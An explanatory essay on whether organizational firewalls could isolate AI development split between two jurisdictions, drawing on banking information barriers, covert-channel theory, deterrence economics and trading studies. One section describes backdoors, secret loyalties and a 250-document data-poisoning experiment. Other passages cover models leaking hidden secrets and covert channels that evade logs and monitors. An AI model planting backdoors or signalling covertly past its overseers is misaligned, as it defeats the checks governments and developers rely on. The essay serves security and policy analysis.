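# Can organizational firewalls isolate AI development between jurisdictions?

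## What organizational firewalls are and what they would have to stop

An organizational firewall is a set of rules, access limits and monitoring that keeps information from passing between parts of one organization, or between partners in a joint project. Regulators often call it an information barrier, and the older banking name is "Chinese wall". It is different from a network firewall, which filters traffic into a computer system. Banks put information barriers between the staff who advise on mergers and the staff who trade shares. Companies planning a merger use them to study each other's business without revealing their price lists to a rival.

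Firewalls would be harder to use for frontier AI, meaning work on the most capable general-purpose models. In segregated development, a company or joint venture does this work in two countries and promises both governments that certain things, such as the trained models or the methods behind them, will not pass between the two countries. Each government has reason to doubt this promise, because both halves of the organization would probably do better by sharing, and the organization writes and enforces its own rules.

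In what follows, a leak is any passage of protected information across the barrier, whether deliberate, careless or compelled. An outsider is anyone who does not control the organization, such as a regulator, a foreign government, a rival or a member of the public. A barrier is credible when outsiders have good reason to believe it works, either because they would detect breaches or because breaches would not be worthwhile.

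### The parts of a firewall

*Chinese Wall or Emperor's New Clothes?* (1988), by the law professor Norman Poser, describes a Chinese wall as a metaphor for a firm's internal rules and procedures. The first one in American securities law followed a leak. In June 1966 Douglas Aircraft told the underwriting department at Merrill Lynch, the broker managing its bond offering, that it had cut its earnings forecasts. The underwriters told colleagues in institutional sales, who told large customers, who sold their Douglas shares. Merrill kept buying the stock for other customers who did not know about the lower forecasts. To settle the case in 1968, Merrill promised the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a written policy confining such information to the underwriting division and a short list of people who needed it. The SEC accepted the policy but wrote that it could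 not determine in advance whether it would be adequate.

*Investment Banking Compliance* (Sacks and Blau, 2025) sets out the minimum that US regulators expect of a broker. Employees receive confidential information only if they need it for their work. The two sides of the barrier sit apart and keep separate databases. When someone has to cross the barrier, the compliance department supervises the exception and keeps a record of it. The department also keeps a secret watch list of companies about which the firm may have confidential information, and checks trading in their shares. Staff take training and sign a statement that they know the rules. Under a 1988 law, the SEC can penalize a firm for inadequate procedures even if nobody has traded on a leak.

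Organizational firewalls tend to fail at reporting lines. When SEC (2012) staff examined brokers' barriers, they found senior executives who received confidential information from one unit while overseeing another that could profit from it, with few or no restrictions. The trade term for such executives is "above-the-wall". The examination covered 19 firms, according to a summary in *Information Barriers at Broker-Dealers* (Rocklen and Catalano, 2012). Examiners also found glass walls around some confidential areas, and firms that did no systematic review when an employee moved from the confidential side to the trading side. An AI venture in which one chief scientist read both units' reports would have the same weakness, even if its doors were well secured.

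Firewalls come in several forms. The banking wall separates departments of one firm. *SYSC 10.2 Chinese walls*, a rule of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, defines it as an arrangement for withholding information held in one part of a business from people in another. Maintaining the wall includes taking reasonable steps to keep it effective and monitored. A clean team is a small group that may see both merging firms' sensitive data before the merger closes. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission advise excluding anyone responsible for pricing or strategy from the team, and sharing only aggregated reports, vetted by lawyers, with the rest of the business. A ring-fenced subsidiary is a separate legal company with its own directors, staff and systems. Its parent keeps ownership but accepts limits on access, as in TikTok's Project Texas for US user data. Escrow places model weights, code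 or keys with one or more third parties, who release them only on agreed conditions. It can use a threshold scheme, which splits a secret so that, say, three of five holders must cooperate to recover it. Several proposals for shared AI development are based on threshold schemes.

Poser drew a distinction that matters for all of these, between walls meant to prevent misuse of information and walls meant to give the firm a legal defence when misuse comes to light. The British rule grants such a defence. Poser thought the evidence that walls work was too weak to justify it, and suspected that at some firms the wall was "nothing but a convenient fiction". A company that needs a firewall to do business in two rival countries faces a similar temptation, because permission to operate there is valuable to it even if the firewall fails.

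### What would have to stay on its own side

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) identifies model weights and research ideas as the main sensitive information in AI. A working firewall would have to cover more than these. The sizes below are rough.

| Item | Size | How it gets across |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers learned in training) | Terabytes for the largest models | One bulk copy |
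| Training code | Megabytes | An attachment, a shared repository |
| Algorithmic insight (know-how about training methods) | Sometimes a sentence | Talk, a glimpse of a screen |
| Training data | Terabytes and up | Bulk copy, or a description of how to rebuild it |
| Evaluation results | A few pages | Reports, meetings, published scores |
| Staff knowledge | No file | A transfer or a new job |
| Model outputs | Small singly, unlimited in total | Ordinary use of the model |

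The things a firewall would have to stop differ enormously in size. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. Copying it over a line that carries one gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours, and an alert security team has a fair chance of noticing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made chatbots usable, is much easier to move. Developers have people choose between pairs of answers, train a second model to predict their choices, and reward the original model for answers the second one scores highly. That description takes up less than 200 bytes. The weights file is more than ten billion times as large, and a person can remember the description and pass it on without copying any file.

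Weights are still the obvious target, since whoever holds a copy can run and modify the model. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that a competitor with stolen weights could serve the model at negligible marginal cost. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, no weight theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is limited reassurance, because a competent thief would leave no public evidence, and the same report describes security across the industry as uneven. EU law already requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to guard against theft and unauthorized access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) lists what the accompanying code of practice expects, including access controls, protection against insider misuse and simulated attacks. But the duty concerns unauthorized access, not transfers that a parent company authorizes between its own units.

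*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the research organization RAND, is the fullest treatment of algorithmic insights and compares them with model weights. Weights can be kept on a few guarded servers, while insights are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories. Stolen weights give the thief one working model at once. A stolen insight is useless without computing power and engineers, but a thief who has both can apply it to every later model. Two well-funded units of the same company already have both. Such insights are valuable because better algorithms greatly reduce the computing power a model needs. Between 2012 and 2023, they halved the amount needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year.

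Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong correlation between how valuable an insight is and how bulky or hard to carry off it is. The attention mechanism behind nearly all current language models could be explained in a phone call. They propose protecting insights with compartments, under restrictions that quickly become severe. At the second of their five security levels, teams share sensitive work only with those who need it. At the third, the company sets up formal compartments with their own access lists. At the fourth, cryptography separates the compartments. At the fifth, nobody may work in more than one of the top compartments, remote work on insights ends, and staff may have to live on site. Even then, the RAND team considers complete isolation of insights extremely difficult and possibly infeasible. The levels are based on the judgement of 20 experts and a literature review,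 not on measured leak rates, so they are better read as an informed guess at what would be needed than as proof that it would suffice.

Access to one item can also reveal others. Weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. Published benchmark scores, or a model's answers and response times, may let an outsider infer part of its architecture. This complicates the handling of evaluation results, the one item both governments might want to let through the firewall, to learn whether a model is dangerous.

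Model outputs are even harder to contain. A company that sells access to a model is constantly releasing its outputs, and a rival or sister unit can train another model on them to gain some of its abilities, a practice called distillation. The company also can't rely on telling the model to keep secrets. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave language models a secret word and asked them for a short story. Many frontier models wrote stories that gave clues to the word. One that was told to hide the word "patience" wrote about a furious day trader demolishing furniture, and such avoidance is itself a clue. Models of 3 and 8 billion parameters did not leak, while those of 12 billion and more did. A single word is far less than a training recipe, but it is worrying that the more capable models leaked more.

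### Information flowing out, tampering flowing in

Besides secrecy, a government hosting half of a joint project has to worry that the other half might tamper with what it receives. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) borrows two standard terms from computer security. Confidentiality means keeping information from getting out, and integrity means keeping systems free of secret or unauthorized changes. The paper divides attacks on integrity into sabotage, which makes a model worse, and subversion, which makes it serve someone else. The cruder kind of subversion is a backdoor, where a trigger phrase sets off bad behaviour. The more advanced kind is a secret loyalty, where the model works for the attacker across many situations without a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne think current models lack the abilities for this but may soon have them.

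A firewall can fail by letting through only a small amount of malicious data. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Those models are small by frontier standards, but the number of documents needed hardly grew with model size. If one unit supplies the other with a training set of many millions of documents, a few hundred malicious ones are easy to miss.

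A barrier against outflow does little to stop tampering. Securing the weights does not help if someone has already poisoned them, and a unit that never sends anything abroad may still install software updates from its parent or take orders from its parent's managers. Protecting against tampering requires separate measures, such as records of where data came from, review of incoming code, and tests of the finished model. Some of these measures conflict with secrecy, because the receiving side usually wants to look inside a component to check it for backdoors, and the sending side may have promised to prevent that.

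### Who would break it

Careless employees are the most ordinary threat. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues rated leaks through people, as opposed to hacking, as highly feasible for adversaries at every skill level, and the RAND team counts casual conversation and conference talks among the major risks. In banking, SEC examiners found in 2012 that staff with confidential information had a good deal of informal contact with staff who could trade on it, with no record of what anyone said. Training, separate offices and logs help because careless employees are not trying to defeat them.

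Firewalls help less when the firm itself profits from leaking. Tuch (2014), in *Financial Conglomerates and Information Barriers*, argues that bank firewalls fail because the market does too little to punish failures and because outsiders struggle to detect the use of inside information, let alone prove it. Both could easily apply to AI. Two sealed units must each pay for experiments that the other has already run, and one remark from a manager ("don't bother with that approach") could save months without anyone copying a file. The people who write the rules and read the logs also work for the firm that benefits from the leak.

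A firewall would also have to withstand a state that compels disclosure. Even if the staff are loyal and the owner is honest, a state can order a company within its reach to hand over what it holds, and may forbid the company to tell anyone. A company policy cannot override a statute. In British finance, for example, the FCA rule lets parts of a corporate group withhold information from each other, but it does not remove any duty to pass on information that arises outside the regulator's own conduct rules. It helps if people and machines within the state's reach never hold the information, or hold it only in encrypted form with the keys kept elsewhere. This is feasible for weights but much harder for what an engineer remembers. The same state could also order tampering, so each government has to consider compulsion in both directions.

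### Three tests

Anyone judging a firewall can put three questions to it.

1. **Does the barrier stop the flow?** The answer has to be item by item. A system that keeps two terabytes of weights in one building may do nothing about a training method, and a low count of recorded leaks may only mean that nobody recorded the conversations.

2. **Can an outsider tell?** *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping weights in a few physical locations, under security that another party can verify. The verifying party might rely on a monitor, a third party who checks that the organization keeps to its barrier and reports breaches. It might also use remote attestation, in which hardware issues a cryptographically signed report of the software it is running. Neither would pick up a phone call between two researchers. Banks at least produce share trades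 that a regulator can compare with what the bank knew; in AI the nearest equivalent may be a sudden, unexplained improvement in one unit's models. Methods for such checks are still immature. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts what AI security most needs, and protocols for auditing AI companies came seventh in importance. Some of the authors work for a firm that sells such audits, a conflict they disclose.

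3. **Does it hold when the owner gains by breaking it?** This is the test that separates a credible barrier from a merely tidy one. Penalties for weak procedures, of the kind the SEC can seek without proving a leak, make neglect costly, but a fine that would deter a broker may look small beside a year's lead in AI. A clean record from a period when the two units had nothing worth taking from each other is poor evidence. The useful record comes from times when a leak would have paid, and it is there that economists have looked, in banks' trading ahead of their own clients' takeovers.

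## What theory says about leaks and credible promises

Computer scientists have asked since the 1970s whether a barrier can stop information completely. Economists have worked out when a firm will keep a promise it would profit from breaking. Most of this work is older than today's AI companies but applies to them with little change.

### The Chinese wall as an access rule

The best-known formal model of an organizational firewall comes from Brewer and Nash's *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), which turned the code of practice for market analysts into rules that a computer could enforce. The model groups all files about one company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict class. Banks, for example, form one class and oil companies another. The computer also records every file that each person has opened.

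Under the read rule, a person may open a file only if it belongs to a dataset they have already opened or to a conflict class in which they have opened nothing. Access therefore depends on what the person has opened before, whereas military systems of the time compared a person's clearance with a document's classification.

An analyst might work for a firm that advises two rival oil companies, A and B, and a bank. On her first day, she may open any of their files. Once she opens A's, the computer system blocks her from opening B's, but she may still open the bank's. If she had opened B's files first, she would have lost access to A's instead.

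The read rule alone does not stop information from leaking through a shared client. Suppose the analyst copies a paragraph about A's drilling plans into the bank's file. A colleague who advises both Oil Company B and the bank can then read it there, though neither of them has opened a forbidden file. Brewer and Nash therefore add a write rule: a person may write to a dataset only if they cannot read confidential files in any other dataset. Once the analyst has opened both A's files and the bank's, she can write to neither. Brewer and Nash proved that the two rules together keep confidential information in its own dataset. In *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised*, Capozucca, Horne and colleagues (2024) confirmed all the original theorems with computer-checked proofs, but they had to tighten some definitions first and could not agree among themselves on how to interpret the write rule.

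In segregated AI development, the two units would replace the rival oil companies. The read rule would bar a chief scientist from reading both units' reports. The write rule would bar an engineer who works on one unit's training runs from editing a code library that both units use. A leak is probably more likely through the shared library, because it could happen without anyone intending it. A researcher who moved from one unit to the other would also break the read rule, because the record of what they have read never expires.

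Brewer and Nash showed that a rule this strict requires a firm to have at least as many analysts as there are competing companies in its largest conflict class, so a venture with two units would need two people for every job that involves confidential material. Sandhu (1992), in *Lattice-Based Enforcement of Chinese Walls*, objected that an analyst with two clients could no longer write anything. He proposed applying the write rule to programs instead of people. The analyst would log in separately for each client, and the programs running in each session could reach only that client's files. This stops malicious software from copying data between clients, but it relies on the analyst not to carry the data across herself. Sandhu thought this was unavoidable because a consultant who wants to leak can always do so by telephone. The proofs cover files on a computer, so they help with model weights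 but do little to address what researchers tell each other.

Brewer and Nash also made an exception for sanitized information, which is data disguised so that readers cannot tell which company it came from. It may be shared freely if there is enough of it to hide the source. Two AI units could not use this exception for evaluation results, because each unit knows its own scores and would attribute the rest to the other.

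### Why some leakage remains

Access rules control who may open what, but they don't address leaks by a person or program that has legitimate access to a secret and a legitimate reason to communicate with the other side. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, gave the example of a customer who gives confidential data to a program that someone else wrote. The program must send its owner a bill, and it can hide some of the customer's data in the amount. If the customer doesn't check the cents, the last two digits can carry any number from 0 to 99, or between six and seven bits. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would cut the leak to "a few bits or tens of bits", and that eliminating it would require much more.

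A program can also leak data without sending a message. It might use the processor heavily to mean 1 and lightly to mean 0, while another program on the same machine measures how fast its own work runs. Security engineers call this a covert channel, a route that nobody designed for communication. Lampson pointed out that, with suitable coding, any nonzero effect on the other program's speed can carry the data. He also saw that leaks are harder to discover than bad work, because a customer can produce wrong answers as evidence but usually has no sign that data has leaked.

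The same reasoning applies to people. A manager who knows both units' results and sets both units' budgets can hardly avoid revealing some of what she knows. If she funds one line of research and turns down another, the researchers learn which one she thinks will work. Hiring plans and chip orders could give similar hints. The outputs of AI models can carry much more information than any of these. Lampson's remedy for the bill was to let the customer calculate it from published prices, so that the program could not affect the amount. For the manager, this would mean setting each unit's budget by a formula agreed in advance, which would solve the problem but remove most of her job.

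A proof that a system follows its access rules does not rule out covert channels. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* (1999), Millen recalls proving that the core of an operating system obeyed the standard military access model. At a meeting just afterward, the system's designer explained that a program with access to secrets could still signal to a program without access by using up the disk quota.

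Engineers usually respond by limiting a channel's capacity. *A Guideline on Covert Channels*, part of the US Defense Department's security criteria of the 1980s, treats more than 100 bits per second as high and less than one bit per second as acceptable in most settings. At one bit per second, the two terabytes of a trillion-parameter model would take about 500,000 years to leak, but a 200-byte description of a training method would take only 27 minutes. Millen likewise objected that capacity limits don't protect encryption keys, which are also short. This matters for escrow, where the other side may already hold the encrypted weights and lack only the key.

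*A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (Gligor, 1993) describes three ways to handle a known covert channel. Designers can eliminate it, usually by no longer sharing the resource that carries the signal, although the separate resources may then sit idle. They can slow it down with noise or delays. Or they can leave it open and record its use, hoping that the risk of exposure deters people from using it. However, the log will not show what leaked if the sender encrypts the message, and innocent activity may look the same as signalling.

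How much closing these channels slows a computer depends on the system. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in 1975 that closing covert channels would slow computers unreasonably. Gligor reports that a later method, randomizing the clocks that programs can see so that timing signals are hard to read, reduced one system's performance by only 5 to 6 percent. Researchers have also proved that particular channels are absent from particular systems. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) cites an earlier proof of this kind that covered signals left in a computer's storage but not timing. It is therefore possible to eliminate a channel that someone has identified and modelled. But Lampson doubted that there was any rigorous way to find every channel in even a moderately complex system, and a company with thousands of employees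 is more complex than that.

Schroeder de Witt (2026) argues in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that a small leak can also do great harm, because a sender who understands the secret will pick the most damaging fact to send. For example, a single bit can reveal whether an expensive experiment worked.

### When a firm keeps its promise

Since some channel will nearly always remain, much depends on whether the firm wants to use it. A firm that cares only about money keeps its wall when the expected penalty for a leak exceeds the gain:

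*p* × *F* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that someone detects the leak and proves it, *F* is the penalty, and *G* is what the firm gains by leaking. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, trace this kind of reasoning to the eighteenth century. In their example, an offence does $1,000 of harm and the authorities catch one offender in four, so a fine of $4,000 makes the expected penalty equal to the harm. A $10,000 fine with one offender in ten caught has the same effect, so a government can save on inspectors by raising fines. Once the fine reaches the most the offender can pay, only better detection will add to deterrence.

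The figures in the table are illustrative.

| Situation | Gain from leaking | Chance of detection and proof | Penalty | Expected penalty | Does the wall hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank trades on a client's secret | $10 million | 25% | $60 million | $15 million | Yes |
| AI company, same penalty | $20 billion | 25% | $60 million | $15 million | No |
| AI company, very large penalty | $20 billion | 25% | $50 billion | $12.5 billion | No |
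| AI company, very large penalty and better detection | $20 billion | 50% | $50 billion | $25 billion | Yes |
| State that ignores foreign penalties | A strategic lead | 100% | None it will pay | Zero | No |

With $20 billion at stake, the bank's penalty would be too small to work even if detection were certain. A $50 billion penalty works only if the chance of detection and proof is above 40 percent, which is hard to achieve when the leak may be a single conversation. The firm also has some control over that chance because it keeps its own logs. Outside audits could raise it, but only for leaks that leave a record.

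The state in the last row may want the lead for military reasons and not assign it a dollar value, and a foreign court has no practical way to collect a fine from it. Better monitoring would reveal a leak to the other government but would not deter the next one. A state can also pressure a company that would rather keep its word into leaking. Suppose the company gains nothing from leaking, but its home government threatens to close a business worth $30 billion if it refuses. The expected foreign penalty is $12.5 billion or $25 billion, so the company loses less by leaking in either case. The home government could also refund the fine.

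Real firms are not this calculating. Polinsky and Shavell note that it takes less to deter people who dislike risk, and a manager who faces prison may be more cautious than the shareholders would like. This is a reason to penalize individuals as well as companies, though penalties on individuals help less when those people live in the country that ordered the leak.

### When both units have the same owner

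In many areas of law, victims help to enforce the rules. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) explains that this is efficient because victims often know who harmed them, and the prospect of damages gives them a reason to come forward. If a supplier passes one customer's designs to that customer's rival, the customer can sue.

There is no such plaintiff when both sides have the same owner. Lee, Nathan and Wang (2024), in *China Walls*, point out that the parts of a banking group have closely aligned interests, so neither side of a leak has reason to sue the other. The communication is also private and easy to deny, and the profit goes to the group as a whole. Two AI units under one parent would be in the same position. If one gave the other a training method, the recipient would get a better model, and the shareholders who own both units would benefit. The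 leak would harm the government that was promised separation, and that government might never learn of it.

This suggests that ownership matters as much as the rules. In a joint venture between two real rivals, each partner has reason to guard its secrets and to sue if they leak. Outside shareholders in a ring-fenced subsidiary might also object if the parent took the subsidiary's research without paying. They would have no reason to object to research coming in from the parent, so their presence helps prevent only transfers out of the subsidiary. Rival partners also wouldn't complain about an exchange that benefited them both but harmed a government.

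### Reputation, whistleblowers and rules against weak walls

Defenders of organizational firewalls can reply that a company caught breaking its promise might lose customers, or its permission to operate in a large market, and that this could cost far more than any fine. For a company that earns much of its income in both countries, this is a serious deterrent. But these losses add to the penalty *F* in the same inequality, and the company suffers them only if the leak comes to light. The weak market discipline that Tuch saw in banking may be weaker still in AI, because customers benefit from a leak that gives them a better model. The threat of exclusion from a market is also less convincing if the government making it has come to depend on the company's products.

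Whistleblowers can raise the chance that a leak is detected. Polinsky (1979), in *Private versus Public Enforcement of Fines*, examines giving the fine to a private party who discovers and reports a violation. The effect of such a reward depends heavily on how many people know about the leak. If 40 employees know, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that someone does is about 55 percent. If only two people know, it is 4 percent. Rewards would therefore help most against large transfers that need many people, such as moving and running another unit's model, and least against a remark between two senior researchers. Money also can't do much for an employee whose own government treats disclosure as a crime.

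The best of the three replies is to punish a weak wall without waiting for proof that anyone misused information. In Shavell's numerical example, an act brings its author a benefit of 50 and has a 10 percent chance of causing harm of 1,000. If the law punishes only actual harm, the penalty must be at least 500 to deter, and someone with less than that to lose will go ahead. If the law punishes the act every time, a penalty of just over 50 is enough. An inspector can detect a missing log or an executive who oversees both sides far more easily than a spoken tip. The SEC already has this power over brokers. Lee and colleagues found no sign of leaks between banks' dealers and their sister funds in trading of the Israeli shekel, and they say that regulators routinely impose large fines for deficient walls.

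Such a rule works well against neglect, but a firm can pass every inspection and still leak on purpose. The regulator must also know what makes a firewall adequate. Shavell argues that when the state knows less than the firm about which acts are dangerous, it does better to penalize actual harm. The state probably does know less than firms about AI training methods, but the harm from a leak is very hard to prove, so neither kind of penalty fits well.

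Where penalties are unlikely or too small, Shavell recommends prevention. If people who pollute a reservoir are hard to catch, the best policy may be to fence off the reservoir. For model weights, prevention means keeping usable copies and keys out of the other state's reach. For training methods, it means that nobody who has worked in one unit can ever work for, manage or advise the other.

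## What trading data show about walls inside banks

Outsiders can't see information cross a wall inside a bank, so economists look for signs of leaks in trading data. If a bank's traders regularly buy shares just before good news that only its lending staff could have known, someone has probably told them, even if no record of the conversation exists. Most studies of this kind have found leaks. The most detailed one found that leaks between currency dealers and their sister funds stopped after US regulators tightened enforcement in 2018.

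### Inferring a leak from its results

The main difficulty is that an affiliate may be well informed for honest reasons. A bank that lends to many carmakers probably has analysts who understand them, and public news can make many investors trade on the same day. Researchers therefore need a comparison group that had the same public information but no access to the confidential information.

The usual design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose a bank's fund normally trades $10 million a day, and trades $16 million on the day the bank's currency desk learns something valuable. Funds with no connection to the bank also normally trade $10 million, and they trade $14 million that day because of public news. The estimated effect of the connection is

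(16 − 10) − (14 − 10) = $2 million.

This calculation assumes that without a leak both groups would have changed by the same amount. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether the two groups moved in parallel in the days beforehand.

The method detects only leaks that someone acted on. If a lender warns a trader to avoid a company's shares, but the trader was not planning to buy any, there is no trade to study. Finding no suspicious pattern is therefore weaker evidence that a wall works than finding one is that it leaks.

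### Leaks from lenders to analysts and traders

*Do Bank-Affiliated Analysts Benefit from Lending Relationships?* (Martin and Chen, 2011) tested the wall between a bank's lenders and its share analysts. Companies that borrow from a bank often give it revenue projections and acquisition plans well before the public sees them. The bank's analysts, who publish forecasts of companies' earnings, are supposed to use only public information.

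Martin and Chen matched records of large shared loans with analysts' forecasts and companies' accounts. They compared a bank analyst's forecasts for a borrower, before and after a loan, with two benchmarks: the same analyst's forecasts for companies that had not borrowed from the bank, and forecasts for the same borrower by analysts who did not work for banks. The first comparison controls for the analyst's general skill and the second for how predictable the borrower was. Relative to these benchmarks, the loan reduced the analyst's error in forecasting the borrower's annual earnings by about 17 percent of the average error.

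The improvement occurred mainly when the borrower had bad news or high credit risk, and when the loan contained financial covenants, which are conditions on the borrower's finances that the lender has to monitor. It appeared only at banks that arranged the loan, not at those that only contributed money. In these cases, the bank's lenders would have had the most private information about the borrower. Analysts might also work harder on a company that has become an important client, which would produce some of the improvement without any leak, but these patterns are difficult to explain that way.

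Rainer Haselmann, Christian Leuz and Sebastian Schreiber looked for evidence that banks traded for their own profit on what their borrowers had told them, which would be more serious than using it in an analyst's public forecast. According to ProMarket's summary, they collected 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events at German banks and firms from 2012 to 2017. European rules allowed a bank to lend to a company and also trade its shares if internal barriers kept the traders from seeing the lenders' information.

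For each event, the researchers compared the borrower's main lender with banks that had no lending relationship with it. Before unscheduled good news, the main lender bought significantly more of the borrower's shares than the other banks did. Before unscheduled bad news, it built up positions that would gain if the shares fell. The difference was larger for unscheduled events, such as profit warnings and merger announcements, than for events in general, which include scheduled earnings reports. Ordinary expertise should help with both scheduled and unscheduled events, so it does not readily explain why the difference was larger for unscheduled ones.

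Haselmann and his colleagues tested the expertise explanation in two other ways. They found that the main lender's trading advantage disappeared after the loan ended, though it should have lasted if it came from understanding the company. They also examined events that involved a borrower and a second, unrelated company, such as a joint venture or a lawsuit. The bank traded the second company's shares successfully around these events, but not around that company's other events. General knowledge of an industry is unlikely to explain that pattern. The advantage was also stronger when the bank had made the borrower a new loan in the previous quarter, which is when it would have received fresh information.

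The banks built these positions through many small trades, and the profits came mostly from events that moved the share price by 2 to 10 percent. This could mean that traders were avoiding regulators' attention, though an honest trader would also split up a large order to avoid moving the price. A regulator who investigates only large trades before dramatic announcements would miss most of this activity.

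The study does not identify who told whom. The researchers suggest that information may pass through the risk management department, which sees the whole bank's exposure to each company and limits what traders may hold. If the department cuts the limit for one company, a trader can guess that the lenders are worried. Banks centralized this information after the 2008 financial crisis to make themselves safer, so the reform may have opened a new path through the wall. Segregated AI development could have the same problem if one safety office saw both units' test results and could halt training.

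### Funds that bought takeover targets

Takeovers offer a simpler test because advance knowledge of them is so valuable. A target's share price rises by about 20 percent on average when the buyer announces the deal, and the investment bank advising the target knows about the deal beforehand. Many of these banks also run mutual funds.

In research published in 2020, Tim Mooney, a finance professor at Thomas Jefferson University, examined 3,846 mergers and 10,803 mutual funds. According to the university's account on Newswise, before a merger was announced, funds bought shares in more than 22 percent of the targets that their affiliated investment bank was advising, compared with only 2 percent of the targets advised by other banks.

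An elevenfold difference is too large to be due to chance, but it could have causes other than leakage. Large banks tend to advise large companies, whose shares many funds buy anyway, and a bank may win advisory work in industries where its funds already invest. The evidence from Germany is more convincing because the advantage began and ended with the loan. Still, Mooney's result concerns the situation that matters most for AI, in which a single secret is very valuable and the two sides share an owner.

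### The studies taken together, and one that found nothing

The December 2024 draft of *China Walls*, by Lee and colleagues, lists eight papers published between 2006 and 2021 that found evidence of breached walls in various settings. They include Martin and Chen's paper and a 2011 paper by Ivashina and Sun on trading that used information from loans. None of the eight uses data from after 2013. The draft also mentions Kondor and Pintér (2022), who studied a later period and found that funds earned more when their affiliated dealers did a larger share of their trading with well-connected clients. This is consistent with the dealers learning something from those clients and passing it on to the funds.

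In contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012) looked for leaks between investment banks and their affiliated trading desks and found none. Studies that find nothing are harder to publish than those that catch a bank misbehaving, so the published count of eight to one probably overstates how often walls failed. The null result may also be correct for the relationship it tested. Regulators would look first at a bank's own trading desk for misuse of merger secrets, so a bank that expected scrutiny there had good reason to maintain that wall.

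But a null result for the trading desk doesn't rule out leaks to someone else. When Merrill Lynch's underwriters leaked the news about Douglas Aircraft in 1966, the firm's large customers sold their shares. A researcher who looked only at Merrill's own trading might have concluded that its wall had held. A test of an AI firewall should therefore cover every unit that could use the information, including contractors and business partners, not only the sister unit named in the agreement.

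### The shekel study

Lee and colleagues had far better data than most earlier researchers. The Bank of Israel collects records of nearly every foreign exchange transaction involving the Israeli shekel, including the names of both parties. All Israeli firms must report, as must foreign firms whose currency trading averages more than $15 million a day. The 2024 draft uses about 20 million trades from January 2019 to March 2024, involving 46 banking groups and 7,775 funds.

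The wall separates a bank's currency dealer, which trades with clients, from the investment funds the same bank owns. A dealer learns valuable things from its clients' orders. If a large client is about to buy shekels, for example, the price will probably rise, and a fund that knew this could buy first. The wall was strict enough that dealers and their sister funds almost never traded with each other. In five years, they made four trades totaling $5.51, while dealers and unaffiliated funds traded about $2.8 billion a day.

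To identify when a dealer had information worth leaking, the researchers used days on which it made a trade in the top 0.1 percent of its own trades by value. They assumed that a firm trades in larger amounts when it knows more. They measured how much the sister fund traded on each day from five days before the large trade to five days after, and compared this with funds that had no ties to the dealer and had never traded with it. A short window was enough because exchange rates reflect private information in about a week. To make firms of different sizes comparable, the researchers expressed changes in trading in standard deviations, which are multiples of the typical variation in each firm's own daily trading.

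The researchers first checked whether their method could detect leaks, because otherwise finding no reaction at the sister funds would mean little. They used funds that regularly traded with the dealer but belonged to someone else, since earlier research had shown that dealers share information with such clients. They left out any fund that traded with the dealer on the day of the large trade or in the next five days, so that the dealer's own business with the fund could not produce the result. Trading at the remaining funds still rose by 0.76 standard deviations on the day of the large trade, so the method could detect sharing where there was good reason to expect it.

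Banks don't have to wall off their funds from each other, so the second check used these funds to test whether a bank's units would share information if nothing stopped them. When one fund made an exceptionally large trade, trading at its sister funds rose by 1.80 standard deviations, more than twice the reaction of the connected funds. This figure excludes sister funds that used the same outside dealers, since a shared dealer could have tipped off both. Among those that shared a dealer, the rise was 3.15 standard deviations.

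The table gives the changes on the day of the large trade.

| Who had the information | Who might have received it | Wall between them? | Rise in the recipient's trading (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer | Outside fund that regularly trades with it | No, but separate owners | 0.76 |
| Dealer | Sister fund | Yes | None detected; rises above 0.53 ruled out |
| Fund | Outside dealer it regularly trades with | No, but separate owners | About 0.19 |
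| Fund | Sister dealer | Yes | None detected; rises above 0.082 ruled out |
| Fund | Sister fund with no dealer in common | No | 1.80 |

As a check, the researchers repeated the exercise for days when a firm made only small or average trades. Connected firms did not react, which supports the idea that the exceptionally large trades carried information and ordinary ones did not.

### How precise the result is

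The dealer-to-fund test detected no leak, but it could have missed one about two-thirds as large as the 0.76 standard deviation rise at connected funds, because it can only rule out a rise above 0.53 with 95 percent confidence. The reverse test is much more precise. It rules out a rise above 0.082, which is less than half the reaction of connected dealers. The tests differ in precision because dealers trade every day, while the typical fund in the data traded only 18 times in five years, so on most days there was nothing to compare.

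The estimates are less informative over a longer period. Averaged over the day of the large trade and the days after it, the estimated reaction of the sister funds is close to zero, but the margin of error extends to about 0.41, which is above the connected funds' reaction of 0.15. The estimate therefore doesn't rule out that dealers told their sister funds as much as they told their regular clients. The same is true in the other direction, where the margin extends to about 0.08 and connected dealers reacted by 0.05. Most of the evidence for the wall therefore comes from a single day's trading.

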